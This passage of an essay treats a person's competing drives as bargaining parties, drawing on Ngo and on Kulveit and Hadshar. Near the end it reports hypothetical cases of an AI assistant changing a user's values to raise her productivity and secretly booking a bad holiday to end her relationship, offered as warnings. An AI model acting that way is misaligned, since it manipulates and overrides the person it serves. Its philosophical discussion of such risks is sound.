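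The evidence on how people make such choices can be read both ways. In Jackson and Yariv's experiments, subjects chose on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three quarters favoured the present, and fewer than 2 percent were time consistent. Millner and Heal reply that the subjects made each choice only once, so the experiments couldn't show whether subjects would abandon a plan. They point to Adams and colleagues' study of household spending, whose results are consistent with households keeping their plans while the members' weights shift.

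An impatient drive also protects itself poorly against later changes. A comment on *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* describes a person who got drunk at a party and feels terrible the next morning. Her wish to be productive then has a reason to weaken her wish to drink, which gives too little weight to the future to resist. In theory, the long-term motive should eventually win, but the commenter adds that many people go on partying for years. Advertising and friends keep reviving the short-term motive, and a person may build partying into her identity, which makes that motive less short-sighted. A minority drive may last longer if the person's friends expect her to act on it.

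### Merging the drives into one

If agreements among drives are so fragile, the woman might do better to replace the drives with a single utility function. The argument for this is one a commenter made about Alice and Bob's cake, that only a merger that maximises a weighted sum, with a coin toss where necessary, achieves all the available gains.

Ngo replies with the example of a marriage. If the husband makes some decisions and the wife makes others, their choices will sometimes clash and waste effort that a single plan would have saved. It would be more efficient for one spouse to decide everything while giving the other's interests their proper weight, but a spouse with all the power would have no reason to keep doing so. So both keep some power and accept the waste, as democracies do.

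A commenter answered that the parties could build their successor together. Each would watch the construction, check that the new agent maximised the agreed sum, and then hand over its resources. Ngo thinks this works only if the parties' values are written down explicitly, which isn't true of a neural network. Building a successor this way also rewards a party for changing itself beforehand. If Alice claims that she gets very angry without cake, she may find it worthwhile to become someone who does, and then she will pass any inspection. The commenter suggested looking at each party's history instead, but Ngo answered that it is hard to tell a sincere change from a better disguise.

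Drives can't inspect a successor. The closest a person comes is writing down her priorities and then consulting the list instead of her feelings. If she writes the list while her drive to work dominates, her drive to play has no way to correct it later. One advantage she has over two strangers is that she can remember what she enjoyed before work took up her evenings.

Another commenter worried that agents with simple, explicit goals can merge most easily, which pressures everyone else to simplify their goals before they understand them. Similarly, when a person feels she must state what she wants from life in a sentence, the drive that is easiest to put into words may gain an advantage unrelated to how much she cares about it.

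Ngo proposes that the parties bargain over ways of making decisions, because they can't foresee every decision they will face. Each might control one kind of decision, or one might divide a resource and the other choose first. If work divides the woman's free hours for the week into two sets and play picks one, each can secure half by its own measure, whatever its weight, without trusting what the other says it wants. Giving each control of separate decisions needn't be wasteful either. If work had decided about the promotion and play about the trip with friends, she would have chosen both, the same result as when they bargained over the two decisions together.

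A single agent could also keep one utility function and choose to listen to its former parts. Ngo compares this suggestion to saying that economists don't need the concept of a company because individuals could make the same contracts separately. The practical difference for a minority drive is that the agent could later choose to stop listening to it.

### Reflection that changes the drives

Kulveit and Hadshar describe a person as a set of parts with different goals, a shared model of the world, and a mechanism that turns the parts' goals into actions. They use this description to ask what an AI assistant should do for someone whose parts disagree, but a person reflecting alone faces the same question.

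A person can follow the current settlement that the mechanism produces. If that is eight hours of work and four of play, she keeps to it, and any drive the mechanism neglects stays neglected. Kulveit and Hadshar warn that a clever assistant may not keep to the settlement. If she asked it to make her more productive, it could reason that she would work more if she stopped caring about her friends, her family, sport and art. It would then fulfil her request by changing the parts of her that shaped it.

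She could instead look for a better bargain among the parts as they are. In another of Kulveit and Hadshar's examples, someone asks an assistant to choose a holiday for her and her partner. After simulating years of her internal dialogue, the assistant concludes that she stays with him only because she fears living alone, and that she really wants to leave. So it books somewhere horrible to make them break up. Even if this served her parts better, it would override the decision they had reached. Kulveit and Hadshar also doubt that all parts would benefit equally from more time to think. Asking the person how she would like to resolve her conflicts doesn't settle the matter, because her preferences about that may conflict too, and many resolutions may be stable.

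Reflection can also change a person's drives until they agree. Suppose the woman loses her wish to play and works all twelve hours on Saturday. None of her remaining drives vetoes this plan or could gain from a different one, and the Nash guarantee holds for each of them. Reflection has therefore gone perfectly if we judge it by the drives she has at the end.

To protect play, she would have to consult the drives she had before the change, and the result would depend heavily on how far back she looked. Suppose that each month she loses 5 percent of her remaining interest in play, too little to notice or object to. After five years she has less than 5 percent of her original interest left. She would never detect the loss by comparing herself with the month before, but she would if she looked back five years. But that longer comparison would also flag the theist who had stopped believing in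 hell, and the reader whose interest in video games vanished along with their fear.
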